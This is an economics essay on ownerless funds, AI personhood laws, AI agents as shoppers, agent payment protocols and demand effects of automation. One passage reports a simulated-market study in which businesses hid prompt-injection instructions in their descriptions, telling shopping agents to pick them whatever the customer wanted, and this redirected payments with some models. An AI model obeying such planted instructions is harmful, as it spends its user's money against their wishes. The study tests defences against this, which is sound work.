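A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, keeps its money in programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. People buy tokens and vote with them on what to do with the money, and the programs make the payments. Alexander's example in 2016 was The DAO, an investment fund with no managers. It still had thousands of owners, the token holders, who could vote, sell their tokens and share in any profit.

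The DAO raised about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. In June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in its code and diverted about a third of the money. The code had run as written, but most of Ethereum's users adopted a changed version of the ledger that returned the money. People could still overrule the software if enough of them agreed, though a smaller theft might not have persuaded them to.

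DAOs still mostly depend on token votes, and a few large holders often decide the result. Courts and legislatures have tended to look for the people involved. In 2023 a US court treated a trading platform called Ooki DAO as an association that regulators could sue, and ordered it to pay about $640,000. Wyoming has let DAOs register as LLCs since 2021. Some DAOs use a Cayman Islands foundation company, which can legally have no members, and therefore no owners, as long as it has a supervisor.

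### Wallets that software controls

A crypto wallet depends on a private key, a secret number that authorises payments. The network checks only the key, not who or what is using it, so a program with the only copy of the key to $1 million in bitcoin can spend the money, while its developer cannot. Alexander imagined a ride-hailing app that used this to operate without a company. The app would take a small cut of each fare and use it to pay anyone who supplied the computing power to run the app. It would keep running even if the government arrested the programmer.

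A program that holds the key to a bitcoin wallet controls the bitcoin but doesn't legally own it. Under present law, software is property and can't own anything, so the bitcoin most likely belongs to whoever deployed the program. If a thief copies the key, only a legal person can sue. With a memberless LLC, the company would own the bitcoin while the program controlled it.

Claw Times reports that an AI agent called Manfred has a crypto wallet and owns its own LLC. The wallet is plausible, but I doubt the agent owns the LLC, because software can do so only if the law accepts it as a member, and no state has clearly done that. Software can direct an LLC without owning it if the operating agreement provides for this.

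### Laws on AI personhood

A legislature could remove the doubt by making AI systems legal persons. Rhee (2024), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?*, argues that the law could grant AI legal personhood, as it once did for companies, and let it serve as a director, partner or member of a firm.

One reason to let AI agents own assets is accountability. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways of holding someone responsible for an agent's actions. The first is to register every agent to a person or company that answers for it. They see a difficulty with this, because courts rarely hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent. The second is to let the injured party sue the agent itself, which is only worthwhile if the agent has assets that a court can seize.

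In the United States, by contrast, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* counts twelve states where legislators have introduced bills since 2022 that deny AI personhood, consciousness or both. It lists four that have passed, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. But Liebman (2026), in *Legislating Nonpersonhood*, explains that North Dakota's legislators removed the ban from their bill before passing it, and the law now only defines "person" for the purpose of reading other state laws. Idaho and Utah prohibit granting personhood to AI, animals or the environment. Tennessee's law excludes AI from its definition of legal personhood, and the governor has signed it, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026).

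Other states are considering similar bills. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed one by 94 votes to 2, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). In Kentucky, a Democratic legislator is proposing a law that would also stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026). California has addressed liability without mentioning personhood. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system can't argue in court that the system caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

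Such bans may do little to stop ownerless companies. Bayern's device doesn't require anyone to treat the program as a legal person, because the LLC is the legal person. Liebman notes that the laws don't change corporate personhood, and cites Linda Halsey's argument that Idaho's ban conflicts with the state's recognition of AI-operated companies. A Missouri bill addresses the problem more directly. It would prevent AI from owning property or serving as a company's manager or director, according to KBIA's *Missouri legislators are concerned about artificial intelligence, want regulations* (2026). Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* describes similar provisions in an Ohio bill. But American courts usually judge a company's internal affairs under the law of the state where it was formed, so founders could register in Delaware and still do business in Missouri.

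### How an ownerless fund could outgrow human owners

Alexander was not worried about his mathematics charity, because a nonhuman owner would have only as much power as its share of the money, which he supposed might be 0.1%. But shares of wealth can change greatly over time, even if nobody makes a bad investment.

Suppose an ownerless fund has 1% of all capital and people have the other 99%. Both earn 8% a year. The fund reinvests everything, while people spend three percentage points of their return, so their capital grows at 5%. The ratio of the fund's capital to people's capital starts at 1/99 and grows by a factor of 1.08/1.05 each year. The fund reaches half of all capital when (1.08/1.05)^t = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / ln(1.08/1.05), or about 163 years. It has 4% of all capital after 50 years, 14% after 100 and 74% after 200.

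The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one of them.

| Change | Years until the fund has half of all capital |
|---|---|
| None | 163 |
| The fund starts with 10% | 78 |
| The fund starts with 0.1% | 245 |
| People spend five points of their return | 97 |
| People spend one point of their return | 494 |
| People also give the fund 0.1% of their capital each year | 110 |
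| The fund loses one point a year to taxes, fees or theft | 244 |
| The fund pays out three points a year | Never |

Giving away a thousandth of their capital each year costs people very little, but it brings the date forward by more than 50 years.

Faster economic growth doesn't necessarily help the fund. If returns rose to 30% and people still spent three percentage points of their return, the fund would take 197 years, because the gap between 30% and 27% growth is proportionally smaller than the gap between 8% and 5%. If people instead kept spending three eighths of their return, their capital would grow at 18.75% and the fund would take 51 years.

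The calculation also leaves out wages. If people saved enough from their wages each year to add 3% to their capital, they would make up for their spending, and the fund would grow no faster than their capital. Automation would therefore help an ownerless fund indirectly, by reducing the wages from which people can save.

The fund in this example comes out ahead because it never spends, even though it invests no better than anyone else. Economists would call this extreme patience, and Anton Korinek has remarked that machines may accumulate wealth simply by being more patient than people. A programmer can set software to reinvest forever, whereas most people want to enjoy some of their money while they are alive.

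A fund doesn't need software to let its wealth grow for decades, however. Peter Thellusson, a London merchant who died in 1797, left most of his fortune to grow untouched until all of his sons and grandsons then living had died. Parliament feared how large the fund might become, and in 1800 it passed a law limiting such accumulation in future. Thellusson's fund survived for decades, but lawsuits and poor management consumed much of the growth. American private foundations today generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year. A foundation that earned 8% a year would then grow by only 3%, and if everyone else's capital grew at 5%, its share of capital would halve about every 36 years.

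A fund would therefore have to avoid heavy taxes, compulsory payouts, theft and bad management for 163 years, which is longer than most institutions last. A fund in a weakly regulated jurisdiction might avoid some of these problems, but it would still need courts somewhere to protect its factories and land.

### When a few people own everything

If a billionaire family spent almost nothing, its wealth would outgrow everyone else's at the same rate as the ownerless fund's. Heirs may divide or spend the fortune, but while it lasts, the economy still has human owners, though most people could be excluded from it.

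Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes a scenario in which a few AI companies absorb much of the world economy, including energy and logistics. Their owners no longer depend on other people as workers or soldiers, so they lose their reasons to support public education or a basic income. Carvalho considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and a more pressing danger than machines that escape human control. He thinks competition policy could help prevent it.

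The two kinds of ownership can also coexist. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which robots become legal persons and control their own earnings, after pledging to give the money to charity and pay small dividends to their creators. Robots become the main producers and consumers, and only a tiny fraction of humans still matter economically, because they own robots in places that still allow it. The scenario is meant to show how such a future could come about, and is not a forecast.

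If a thousand families owned all the capital, the economy would still serve human purposes, however odd. Alexander suggested that the very rich might order glacier water from Pluto because they couldn't think of anything better to buy. An ownerless fund that reinvested everything would buy nothing for people to consume. But the two economies might look much the same to someone with no wages and no shares.

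The remedies would differ more. Alexander hoped that governments and charities would give every citizen a few shares. A government could take those shares from an ownerless fund without making any individual owner poorer, but to take them from a thousand families it would have to overcome the resistance of the richest people in the world.

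## How machines become buyers

Some printers order their own ink, and some people now let an AI assistant buy their shoes. Software places both orders, but a person still pays and benefits. The table compares these purchases with a third kind, in which an agent spends money from its own wallet.

### Shoes, ink and computing

| Purchase | Who chooses | Whose money | Whose want |
|---|---|---|---|
| An assistant buys running shoes for its user | The assistant, within the user's request | The user's | The user's |
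| A printer orders ink when it runs low | A fixed rule that the owner accepted | The owner's | The owner's |
| An agent pays from its own wallet for the computers it runs on | The agent | Money that the agent controls | Unclear |

The assistant takes over much of the choosing but nothing else. The printer takes over even less, because its owner chose the printer and signed up for the ink, and the rule only determines when to send more. If the printer is in a law firm, the ink is intermediate demand, just as it was when an office manager ordered it.

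An AI agent with a wallet is harder to classify. Suppose it charges $10 to translate a document and spends $4 on rented computing to do it. It chooses the supplier and controls the money, although whoever deployed it most likely owns that money legally. It needs the computing to keep running, so it resembles a person who works to buy food.

Analysts at the research firm Gartner call a nonhuman economic actor that pays for goods or services a "machine customer". The printer, the assistant and the translating agent all fit this definition, because a machine customer can buy for itself or for someone else. A machine consumer, which buys things for its own sake, would be rarer, and only the translating agent comes close to being one.

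*When AIs become consumers* (Rushkoff, 2025) describes a future in which such agents replace people as customers, an idea it attributes to technology billionaires. Trillions of AIs could earn cryptocurrency by working for companies and spend it on energy, memory, network access and processing power. Rushkoff doubts that current technology will lead to much more than a market correction. His account also gives reason to doubt that these AIs would be consumers at all, because they buy computing to do their jobs better. That makes it intermediate demand, like the battery maker's lithium. The translating agent's $4 is a cost of the translation that its client ordered.

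How the other $6 is used matters more. If it goes to the agent's owner, a person or company has made an ordinary profit. If the agent spends it on renting more computers to translate more documents, the agent is investing. The agent would consume as a person does only if it spent the $6 on computing that served no client or owner.

Official statistics would not show such a consumer. Under the international rules for national accounts, only households, governments and non-profit organisations that serve households can consume, and a company's purchases count as either inputs or investment. A human translator's lunch counts as consumption even though it keeps her working, while the electricity that keeps an AI translation agent working counts as an input. The rules are based on the assumption that the economy exists for people. Records of an AI's purchases can't settle whether it could have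 wants that deserve the same treatment, since that is a question about minds.

### How an agent buys a pair of shoes

Tom tells his AI agent to buy running shoes in size 43 for at most $120, with delivery by Friday. This request is the agent's mandate. He has not mentioned the colour, the width or whether he would accept last year's model, so the agent has to guess or ask. Hadfield and Koh compare this to writing a contract, because in both cases nobody can list in advance what they would want in every situation.

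The agent then searches for shoes, but only in shops that let it in. Digiday's *The case for and against brands blocking AI agents* reports that Amazon blocked Meta's personal agent, Muse, from shopping on its site for customers but may reverse the decision. Walmart plans to admit Muse on its own terms. United Airlines bans outside agents from booking flights because it fears automated bookings could break aviation rules. Agreements between large companies, unknown to Tom, therefore partly determine what his agent can find.

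Suppose the agent selects a pair for $105. It then needs a payment credential, which is proof that lets the shop collect Tom's money. If Tom gives the agent his card number, a mistake or a fraudulent website could cost him up to his card's limit. A safer credential is a token that works only at this shop and only up to $105.

Finally, someone has to bear the cost if the purchase goes wrong. The token would stop the agent from ordering twelve pairs, but not from ordering the wrong size. American law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card charges to $50, so Tom's liability depends on whether he authorised the purchase. Digiday reports that the retailer Target changed its terms ahead of a partnership with Google's Gemini and now treats anything an agent buys for a shopper as authorised by the shopper. Under terms like these, Tom could still send the shoes back if the shop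 accepts returns, but he would find it harder to dispute the charge.

### Payment schemes

Several companies introduced payment schemes for agents in 2025. The schemes overlap, but each began with a different part of the problem.

| Scheme | Company | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Pay | Mastercard | A token that replaces the card number and identifies a registered agent |
| x402 | Coinbase | Payment in digital dollars for each request to a server |
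| Agent Payments Protocol | Google | A signed record of what the user approved |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | A way for ChatGPT to send a shop an order and a limited payment token |
| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | A way for a shop to tell a recognised agent from a hostile bot |

Google's scheme deals with the mandate. If Tom is present, he signs the finished basket. If he wants the agent to buy without him, he signs limits in advance, such as the size and the highest price. In a dispute, the shop and the bank can compare the order with what he signed. The OpenAI and Stripe scheme focuses on the checkout. The shop receives a token from Stripe, a payments company, then charges the customer and ships the goods as usual.

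These four card-based or general schemes mostly help a person's agent buy from an ordinary shop. The cryptocurrency company Coinbase designed x402 for programs that buy from other programs. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) describes how it works. A program asks a server for something, such as a weather forecast. The server replies with its price and an old but previously little-used web code, 402 "Payment Required". The program then repeats the request with a signed payment attached, usually in USDC, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator submits the payment to a blockchain and pays the network fee. The buyer needs only a wallet, and the price can be as low as a tenth of a cent, far too little for a normal card payment.

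### The November 2026 sales

Americans spent $15.6 billion online on Cyber Monday and $48.6 billion over the five days starting on Thanksgiving, according to Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026). Adobe, which tracks visits to American shopping sites, also found that visits from AI services on Cyber Monday had risen 91% in a year. It counted people who clicked links from chatbots to shops, not purchases made by agents.

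Visits from shoppers referred by chatbots were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than other visits and brought in 103% more revenue on average, which implies that their orders were about 18% larger. These figures don't show that chatbots make people spend more, because someone who has already compared ten pairs of shoes in a chat is probably ready to buy one.

The growth rates also don't show how large this channel is. Search Engine Journal's *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic* (2026) notes that Adobe did not publish the share of visits or revenue that came from AI. AI services would have brought in about 4% of revenue if they supplied 2% of visits, and about 18% if they supplied 10%.

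The largest figure in the news came from Salesforce, which sells shopping agents and other software to retailers. It forecast that AI and agents would influence $75.8 billion of the $357 billion that people would spend online worldwide in the week up to Cyber Monday. IT Masters Mag's *Cyber Week 2026* (2026) explains that Salesforce extrapolated from its own data, other companies' data and assumptions about the market. Influence is a loose standard, since the whole price of a scarf could count if a woman asks a chatbot for gift ideas and then buys the scarf herself. Digiday describes the previous year's figure, $67 billion, as sales that AI agents "drove", which makes it easy to mistake for purchases by software.

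Far fewer people let an AI agent buy for them than use AI to search. A Salesforce analyst said in KTVU's *Black Friday online orders up 5% as AI, social shopping surge* that one in five shoppers now starts a search in an AI tool, but only about 8% have ever used an agent to make a purchase. The marketing software company Klaviyo found that only 6% were comfortable with letting an agent buy for them, according to Business News This Week's *AI Agents Boost Holiday Shopping Revenue* (2026). Shopify's president told investors in November that AI shopping agents were selling 3.3 times as much as on the previous Black Friday. He did not give the amount, so the earlier sales may have been very small.

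None of these companies published the total value of the purchases that agents completed, so any estimate is a rough guess. If the 8% of shoppers who have tried it let agents make a tenth of their online purchases, which is probably an overestimate, agents would account for 0.8% of online sales. *US-Weihnachtsgeschäft* (etailment, 2026) reports that Adobe expected Americans to spend $275.1 billion online in November and December, and agents' share of that would be about $2.2 billion. American retailers sell over $7 trillion of goods a year, only about a sixth of it online, so agents would account for roughly 0.13% of all retail sales.

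Bots made up 27% of the traffic to online shops on Black Friday, according to Salesforce figures in Moneycab's *Salesforce* (2026), and most of them came from Meta and Google. A search engine's bot can read a thousand product pages, and so add a thousand visits, without buying anything.

### Payments between machines

*Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (2026) cites about 130 million x402 transactions by May 2026 and describes the protocol as having grown from a prototype into infrastructure. But the number of payments is a poor measure of demand when a payment costs its sender almost nothing. Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, therefore examined where the money went.

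A study of Base, the main blockchain for x402, found 136.7 million payments from September 2025 to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in total, or about 32 cents each. Fake payments were hard to detect because the usual warning signs are also common in legitimate payments by agents. A real agent may pay the same tiny amount at regular intervals, and a legitimate company may fund thousands of agents' wallets from one account. The researchers instead checked whether the money ever reached anyone outside the group of wallets that sent it.

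| Type of payment | Share of payments | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious: a wallet pays itself, or the money provably never leaves a closed group | 21% | $23.9 million |
| Internal: payer and recipient belong to the same linked group | 64% | $7.4 million |
| Unattributed: the money reaches someone outside any known group | 15% | $12.8 million |

Three wallets that paid almost only themselves produced 27 million of the payments, nearly all in one campaign in November 2025. In the largest of the linked groups, a funder distributed $10,000 among 337 wallets in amounts of $40 or $50. These wallets made over 31 million payments to a single recipient, which sent about 98% of its income back to the funder.

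Ling and colleagues do not call the internal payments fake, because a platform that manages wallets for its customers might produce the same pattern while serving real demand, much as a bank moves money between its own accounts. They conclude only that independent demand was at most $20.3 million, the sum of the internal and unattributed payments. Only $188,000 of the unattributed money can be traced to a service in x402's public catalogue. The true amount could be anywhere between these figures, because private services outside the catalogue may have earned some of the rest.

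The catalogue shows little sign of a busy market. It listed over 25,000 services that accepted payment on Base, but they had only 811 recipients among them, of whom 249 had earned at least $10. Payments are also cheap to create. Anyone could reproduce all 136.7 million for about $356,000 in network fees, which the facilitators pay.

Using a less exact method, Ling and colleagues found another $9.0 million of x402 payments on Solana, a second blockchain. Even if every payment on both chains were real, the total would be about $1 for every $100,000 of American retail sales in the same period. At the peak of Cyber Monday, Americans spent $17.5 million online every minute. At that rate, they would match nine months of payments on Base in about two and a half minutes, and the $188,000 in less than a second.

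The remaining payments may not come from machine consumers either. A blockchain record doesn't show whether an AI agent, a simple script or a person testing a website sent the money. An agent that pays for data to answer its user's question is buying an input, as the translating agent did when it bought $4 of computing.

### How agents choose

An agent that buys for someone may not buy what that person would have chosen. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), by a team mostly at Microsoft, tested this in a simulated market. AI assistants ordered for up to 100 customers from up to 300 businesses, which also had AI agents. The businesses were Mexican restaurants in one version and contractors in another. The assistants could search, exchange messages, receive offers and pay.

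Each customer wanted certain dishes and features, such as live music, and an order missing even one of them was worthless. The researchers valued a complete order at twice its average price. If that average was $12, an assistant that found everything for $11 gained its customer $13 ($24 minus $11). One that paid $9 at a restaurant without the live music its customer wanted lost the customer $9.

When the assistants received the three best matches for each request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. When they had to search for themselves, they and other leading models did worse, but still beat the simple rule of buying from the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes.

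AI assistants often did worse when they had more businesses to choose from. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer lists led assistants to contact more unsuitable businesses, which then sent the first offers.

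The order of offers mattered because the assistants rarely waited to compare them. They accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never. Even GPT-4.1, which compared the most in one of the tests, chose the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Taking the first of three equally good offers does no harm, but if most customers used such agents, a restaurant could gain more from faster replies than from better food. Instructing the agents to always wait for several offers might help, much as routine checks made Claudius a better shopkeeper in Anthropic's vending experiment.

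The researchers also let businesses cheat in their descriptions. Some claimed fake awards, invented reviews or warned of food poisoning at rival restaurants. Others used prompt injection, which means hiding instructions to the agent in the description, such as an order to choose this restaurant whatever the customer wants. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of these tactics. With GPT-4o and two smaller models, prompt injection often redirected all payments to the cheating business. Fake awards and reviews also worked on the two smaller models.

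Bansal and colleagues tested models from 2025, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully. The customers, menus and businesses were artificial, and customers could not learn from a bad meal and avoid the restaurant next time. The large differences between models are probably a better guide to real markets than any single percentage, since people who make the same request through different agents could get very different results.

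### Bargaining between agents

When agents haggle, the price can also depend on which agent each side uses. Hadfield and Koh cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found "large disparities" in the deals that different AI agents obtained. Suppose a used bicycle is worth $60 to its seller and $100 to a buyer. Two equally good agents might agree on $80. If the seller's agent is better and gets $92, the buyer still gains $8 and may never learn that an equally good agent would have saved her $12. Over hundreds of purchases a year, such losses would add up, and they would fall mainly on people who couldn't afford the best agents.

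People can also gain an advantage by making their agents stubborn. The economist Thomas Schelling observed long ago that you can do better by sending a negotiator who is less eager for a deal than you are. Programming an agent to be exactly stubborn enough is much easier than finding a human who is. But if each side in the bicycle sale instructs its agent to accept no less than $30 of the $40 gain, the agents can't agree and both sides get nothing. Hadfield and Koh warn of a race to the bottom in which everyone has a reason to choose a tougher agent and many worthwhile deals fail.

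### Giving up the choice

People may gradually let AI agents decide what they buy. Suppose Sophie spends $800 a month on groceries. At first her agent fills a basket and she approves it. After approving every basket for half a year, she lets the agent spend up to $800 a month without asking her. She still pays for the food and eats it, but a food company that wants her money now has to get her agent to choose its products.

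This can change what companies make. Suppose two soups cost the same and 60% of shoppers prefer Anna's to Ben's. If agents buy Ben's 70% of the time because his computers answer faster, Ben will expand and Anna will cut back. Hadfield and Koh note that agents' mistakes need not distort prices if every buyer is small and the mistakes are independent and cancel out. But if millions of agents ran on a few models and shared a habit of taking the first offer, their mistakes would not be independent.

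Delegation could still leave shoppers better off. Software can check far more shops than a person would, which puts downward pressure on prices. Hadfield and Koh also cite a model by Dai and Koh (2024) in which agents' imperfect choices lower prices enough that consumers gain more than they lose from the mistakes.

But a wider search does not always make up for a poor understanding of what someone wants. In a model by Annie Liang, AI copies of people search an unlimited pool for a good match. If a match depends on enough traits, small errors in the copies lead to worse matches than people would get by meeting just two candidates themselves. Choosing groceries involves fewer traits than choosing friends, so Sophie's agent has an easier task.

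The company that supplies the agent may also influence the choice. According to IT Masters Mag, Salesforce estimated that a third of retailers would have their own shopping agents during the November sales, and that shoppers who used such agents spent 8% more per order. People planning a large purchase may be more likely to ask for help, but a shop also has little reason to offer an agent that recommends buying less. Claims about the benefit to retailers vary widely. IT Masters Mag reports that shops with agents grew their sales seven times as fast as shops without them, while The Agile Brand Guide's *The First Agentic Holiday Season* (2026) says they grew 69% faster.

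Sophie can cancel the mandate whenever she likes, because the money is hers. But if most other households kept their mandates, she would return to shops that stock what agents buy, which might no longer include Anna's soup.

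## Who buys the output when wages fall

Sophie's agent can spend $800 a month on groceries only because Sophie has the money. If she loses her job and finds no other income, the shops lose a customer, even though no machine has started buying food. People displaced as workers can therefore be displaced as consumers too.

### Nine missing from a hundred

National income doesn't have to fall when wages do, because the money can go to owners of capital instead. But owners tend to be richer, and richer people usually spend a smaller share of each extra dollar. Economists call this share the marginal propensity to consume. Suppose national income is 100, workers spend 95% of what they receive and owners spend 50%. The table shows what happens if workers' income falls from 60 to 40.

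| | Labour receives 60 | Labour receives 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' spending | 57 | 38 |
| Owners' spending | 20 | 30 |
| All household spending | 77 | 68 |
| Spending needed from investment, government and net exports | 23 | 32 |

To keep output at 100, buyers other than households have to buy another 9. If they stay at 23, firms sell only 91 and cut production to match. That lowers everyone's income, so households cut back again. Output stops falling at about 72 (23/0.32), where household spending, at 68% of income, plus the other buyers' 23 equals total income. Workers then receive 29 instead of 60. Owners receive 43, only slightly more than their previous 40, although their share of the total is much larger.

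This is a worst case because it holds prices, interest rates and government policy fixed. Most of the dispute is about how much they would adjust.

### The Citrini memo

In February 2026, Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* brought the argument to Wall Street. It is a fictional memo dated June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its peak. The firm called it a scenario, not a prediction.

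In the memo, companies lay off office workers and spend part of the savings on more AI. The laid-off workers spend less, so companies that sell to them lose revenue and turn to AI to protect their margins, which leads to more layoffs. A product manager who earned $180,000 ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down the pay of other drivers. Citrini calls this a loop with "no natural brake", because weak demand doesn't slow purchases of AI when AI costs less than the staff it replaces. In the memo's example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million on staff and $20 million on AI.

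The story leaves out where the lost wages go. The company's staff lose $30 million, but its AI suppliers gain $15 million and its own costs fall by $15 million. That $30 million is still income for someone, unless the company's sales fall or it cuts its prices. Citrini uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy. But GDP counts final spending, so it can't keep growing for long unless somebody buys the output. The record spending on data centres in the memo could sustain demand for a while. For the economy to crash, the people and firms who receive the money must also stop spending and investing it.

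Markets fell anyway. Bloomberg Government's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Smith (2026), in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, thought traders had taken fright and sold the companies the memo named. One was DoorDash, whose delivery app was easy to copy long before AI could write code. He also objected that Citrini had no explicit model of the economy, so nobody could check why the economy in its scenario crashed. Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, complained that the scenario stops at the first step and leaves out how much more people would buy once intelligence became cheap.

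The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that job postings for software engineers were up 11% in a year, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral doomsday AI essay*. Citadel also argued that replacing office workers on a large scale would drive up the price of compute until people were again cheaper for some tasks. It thought a lasting fall in demand would require faster adoption, near-total replacement of labour, no fiscal response, almost no new investment and unlimited growth in compute, according to the passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026).

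That list is stricter than necessary, because replacement doesn't have to be near-total if the other responses are weak. In the example above, labour's share of income fell only from 60% to 40%, but output fell by more than a quarter because nothing else made up for the lost spending.

Lichtenberg also describes a historical case that both sides can cite. In Britain in the late 18th and early 19th centuries, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a period the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels pause". Workers can evidently miss out on growth for decades, but output kept growing throughout, so there must have been buyers for it.

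### Why firms might not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) shows why firms might keep laying off workers even if they all know that layoffs destroy the demand they depend on.

Suppose ten identical firms make up an industry. A worker costs $100 a day and an AI system that does the same job costs $30, so replacing her saves $70. She recovers 30% of her lost pay from a new job or benefits, and she spends half her income on the industry's products. The industry therefore loses $35 a day in sales. But the ten firms share that loss, so the firm that dismissed her loses only $3.50.

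Some jobs are harder to automate than others. Suppose the extra cost of fitting AI into a job starts at zero and rises by $1 for every percentage point of jobs already automated. Each firm then automates 66.5% of its jobs, where the extra cost reaches $66.50. If the ten firms could decide together, they would count the full $35 loss and stop at 35%. Profits would then be about $6 a day per job higher than with no automation, instead of about $1 higher. No firm gains by holding back alone, because its best choice is the same whatever its rivals do. A monopolist would also stop at 35%, because it would bear the whole loss.

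Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that among the policies they consider, only a tax on automation fully corrects the problem. In the example, the tax would be $31.50 a day for each automated job. A universal basic income wouldn't correct it, because people would receive the income whether or not they had lost their jobs, so each layoff would still reduce the industry's sales by the same amount. This argument is about firms' incentives, and a basic income could still keep total spending up.

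The model also shows less than the paper's title suggests. It explains why firms might automate more than is good for them, but it does not show that the economy would shrink. In the basic version, every firm keeps producing the same amount, so weaker demand lowers the price instead of output. Profits and wages fall, but the calculation leaves out what buyers gain from lower prices. The basic version also assumes that owners spend nothing on the industry's products, though Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that firms still automate too much when they relax this assumption.

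### When the loop fades and when it runs away

*Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) models the Citrini loop mathematically. In the model, automation lowers the labour share and new tasks for people raise it. When demand is weaker than firms expected, their margins shrink and they automate more, which lowers the labour share further.

Chen describes three outcomes. If new tasks appear faster than machines take over old ones, the labour share holds or rises. If machines take over tasks somewhat faster than new ones appear, the labour share settles at a lower level. Above a certain rate of improvement in AI, lower demand and further automation reinforce each other, and the labour share collapses to zero unless the government steps in.

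The paper's own numbers don't support its account of the third outcome. Chen simulates AI capability growing by 5%, 20% and 40% a year and says that the last case illustrates the runaway loop. Without new tasks, the threshold for that loop is (1 − βc)/(βc) × f, where β is how strongly weak demand speeds up automation, c is the share of wages that workers spend, and f is how readily firms substitute AI for people. With Chen's values of 0.30, 0.85 and 0.15, the threshold is about 44%, and new tasks raise it further, so even the 40% case falls below it. Chen also claims that readier substitution makes the economy less stable, but the stability condition in the printed proof implies the opposite.

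The loop also depends on firms being surprised, because they automate more when demand falls short of what they expected. Once they expect weak demand, this part of the loop stops, even though the lost wages don't come back. Chen assumes that owners spend only 15% of their income, but acknowledges estimates of 30% to 40%. If labour's share fell from 56% to 40%, consumption would fall by 11% of national income under Chen's assumption, but by 8% if owners spent 35%.

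Chen calls the work a stress test, and it is more useful for identifying what would have to go wrong than for forecasting. In 2,000 simulations with randomly varied assumptions, the typical result was harmless, but in about 14% of them demand fell short by more than 30%. That share depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the assumptions, so it is not the probability of a crisis.

### Falling prices

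In *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (Marginal Revolution, 2026), the economist Tyler Cowen answers no. He argues that the many new goods must sell at prices most people can afford, because AI companies need buyers to earn revenue. Lower prices also make savings worth more. If prices fall by 20%, $10,000 in the bank buys what $12,500 did before, which may encourage its owner to spend.

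Cheaper goods help people who keep their income, but a laid-off designer with no income or savings gains very little. Companies that face little competition may keep what they save as profit instead of lowering prices, and rent or care for the elderly may not get much cheaper. The AI companies' revenue could come from other firms and rich households, so it isn't evidence that most people can afford the output.

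Debt makes falling prices dangerous, because mortgage payments stay the same in dollars when pay falls. In Chen's formula, a borrower who earns 1.5 times her debt payments has about a 2% chance of defaulting in a year. If she permanently loses 20% of her income, the chance rises to 18%, and if she loses 30%, it rises to 40%. These figures are based on an assumed distribution of incomes, not on actual borrowers, but they show how people could fall behind on their loans even as prices fell.

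### Interest-rate cuts

A central bank can support demand by making it cheaper to borrow. A factory that costs $100 million and earns 6% a year is a bad investment if the owner borrows at 7% and a good one at 5%. *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026) finds that cheaper borrowing could determine whether the economy slumps or booms.

In the main example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40% to 43% and lets the economy produce 10% more. If the central bank keeps inflation-adjusted interest rates unchanged, output eventually falls by about 7%. Owners' income stays the same, since they get a larger share of a smaller total, while workers' income falls by about 12%. If the central bank keeps everyone in work, output rises by 10%, and workers' income rises by 4% to 5% despite their smaller share.

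Two problems can prevent full employment. At first, firms need fewer workers for any given amount of output, so real wages have to fall to keep people employed. Employers seldom cut pay in dollars, so that usually means prices have to rise, and the central bank has to choose between inflation and unemployment. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment requires interest rates below zero. But savers would rather hold cash than lend at a large loss, so the central bank can't cut rates far below zero.

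Fornaro and Wolf therefore suggest subsidising employment or cutting taxes on labour, which makes people cheaper to hire and supports their incomes. This would work less well near full automation, when some people might add no value to a firm even if they worked for free.

### Owners' spending and investment

Owners could replace the workers' lost spending with their own, but only if they want more goods. Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, describes an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for ten owners. Each owner wants at most ten fish and ten coconuts a day. When machines take over both jobs, the workers have nothing to spend. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200.

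In his numerical version, labour's share falls from 60% to 5%. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar and owners 20 cents, and households also spend a basic amount that doesn't depend on their income. That amount rises only from 38 to 40 when prices fall by 30%, because people already have most of what they want. Output drops from 100 to about 52. For output to stay at 100, the basic amount would have to double to 76.5.

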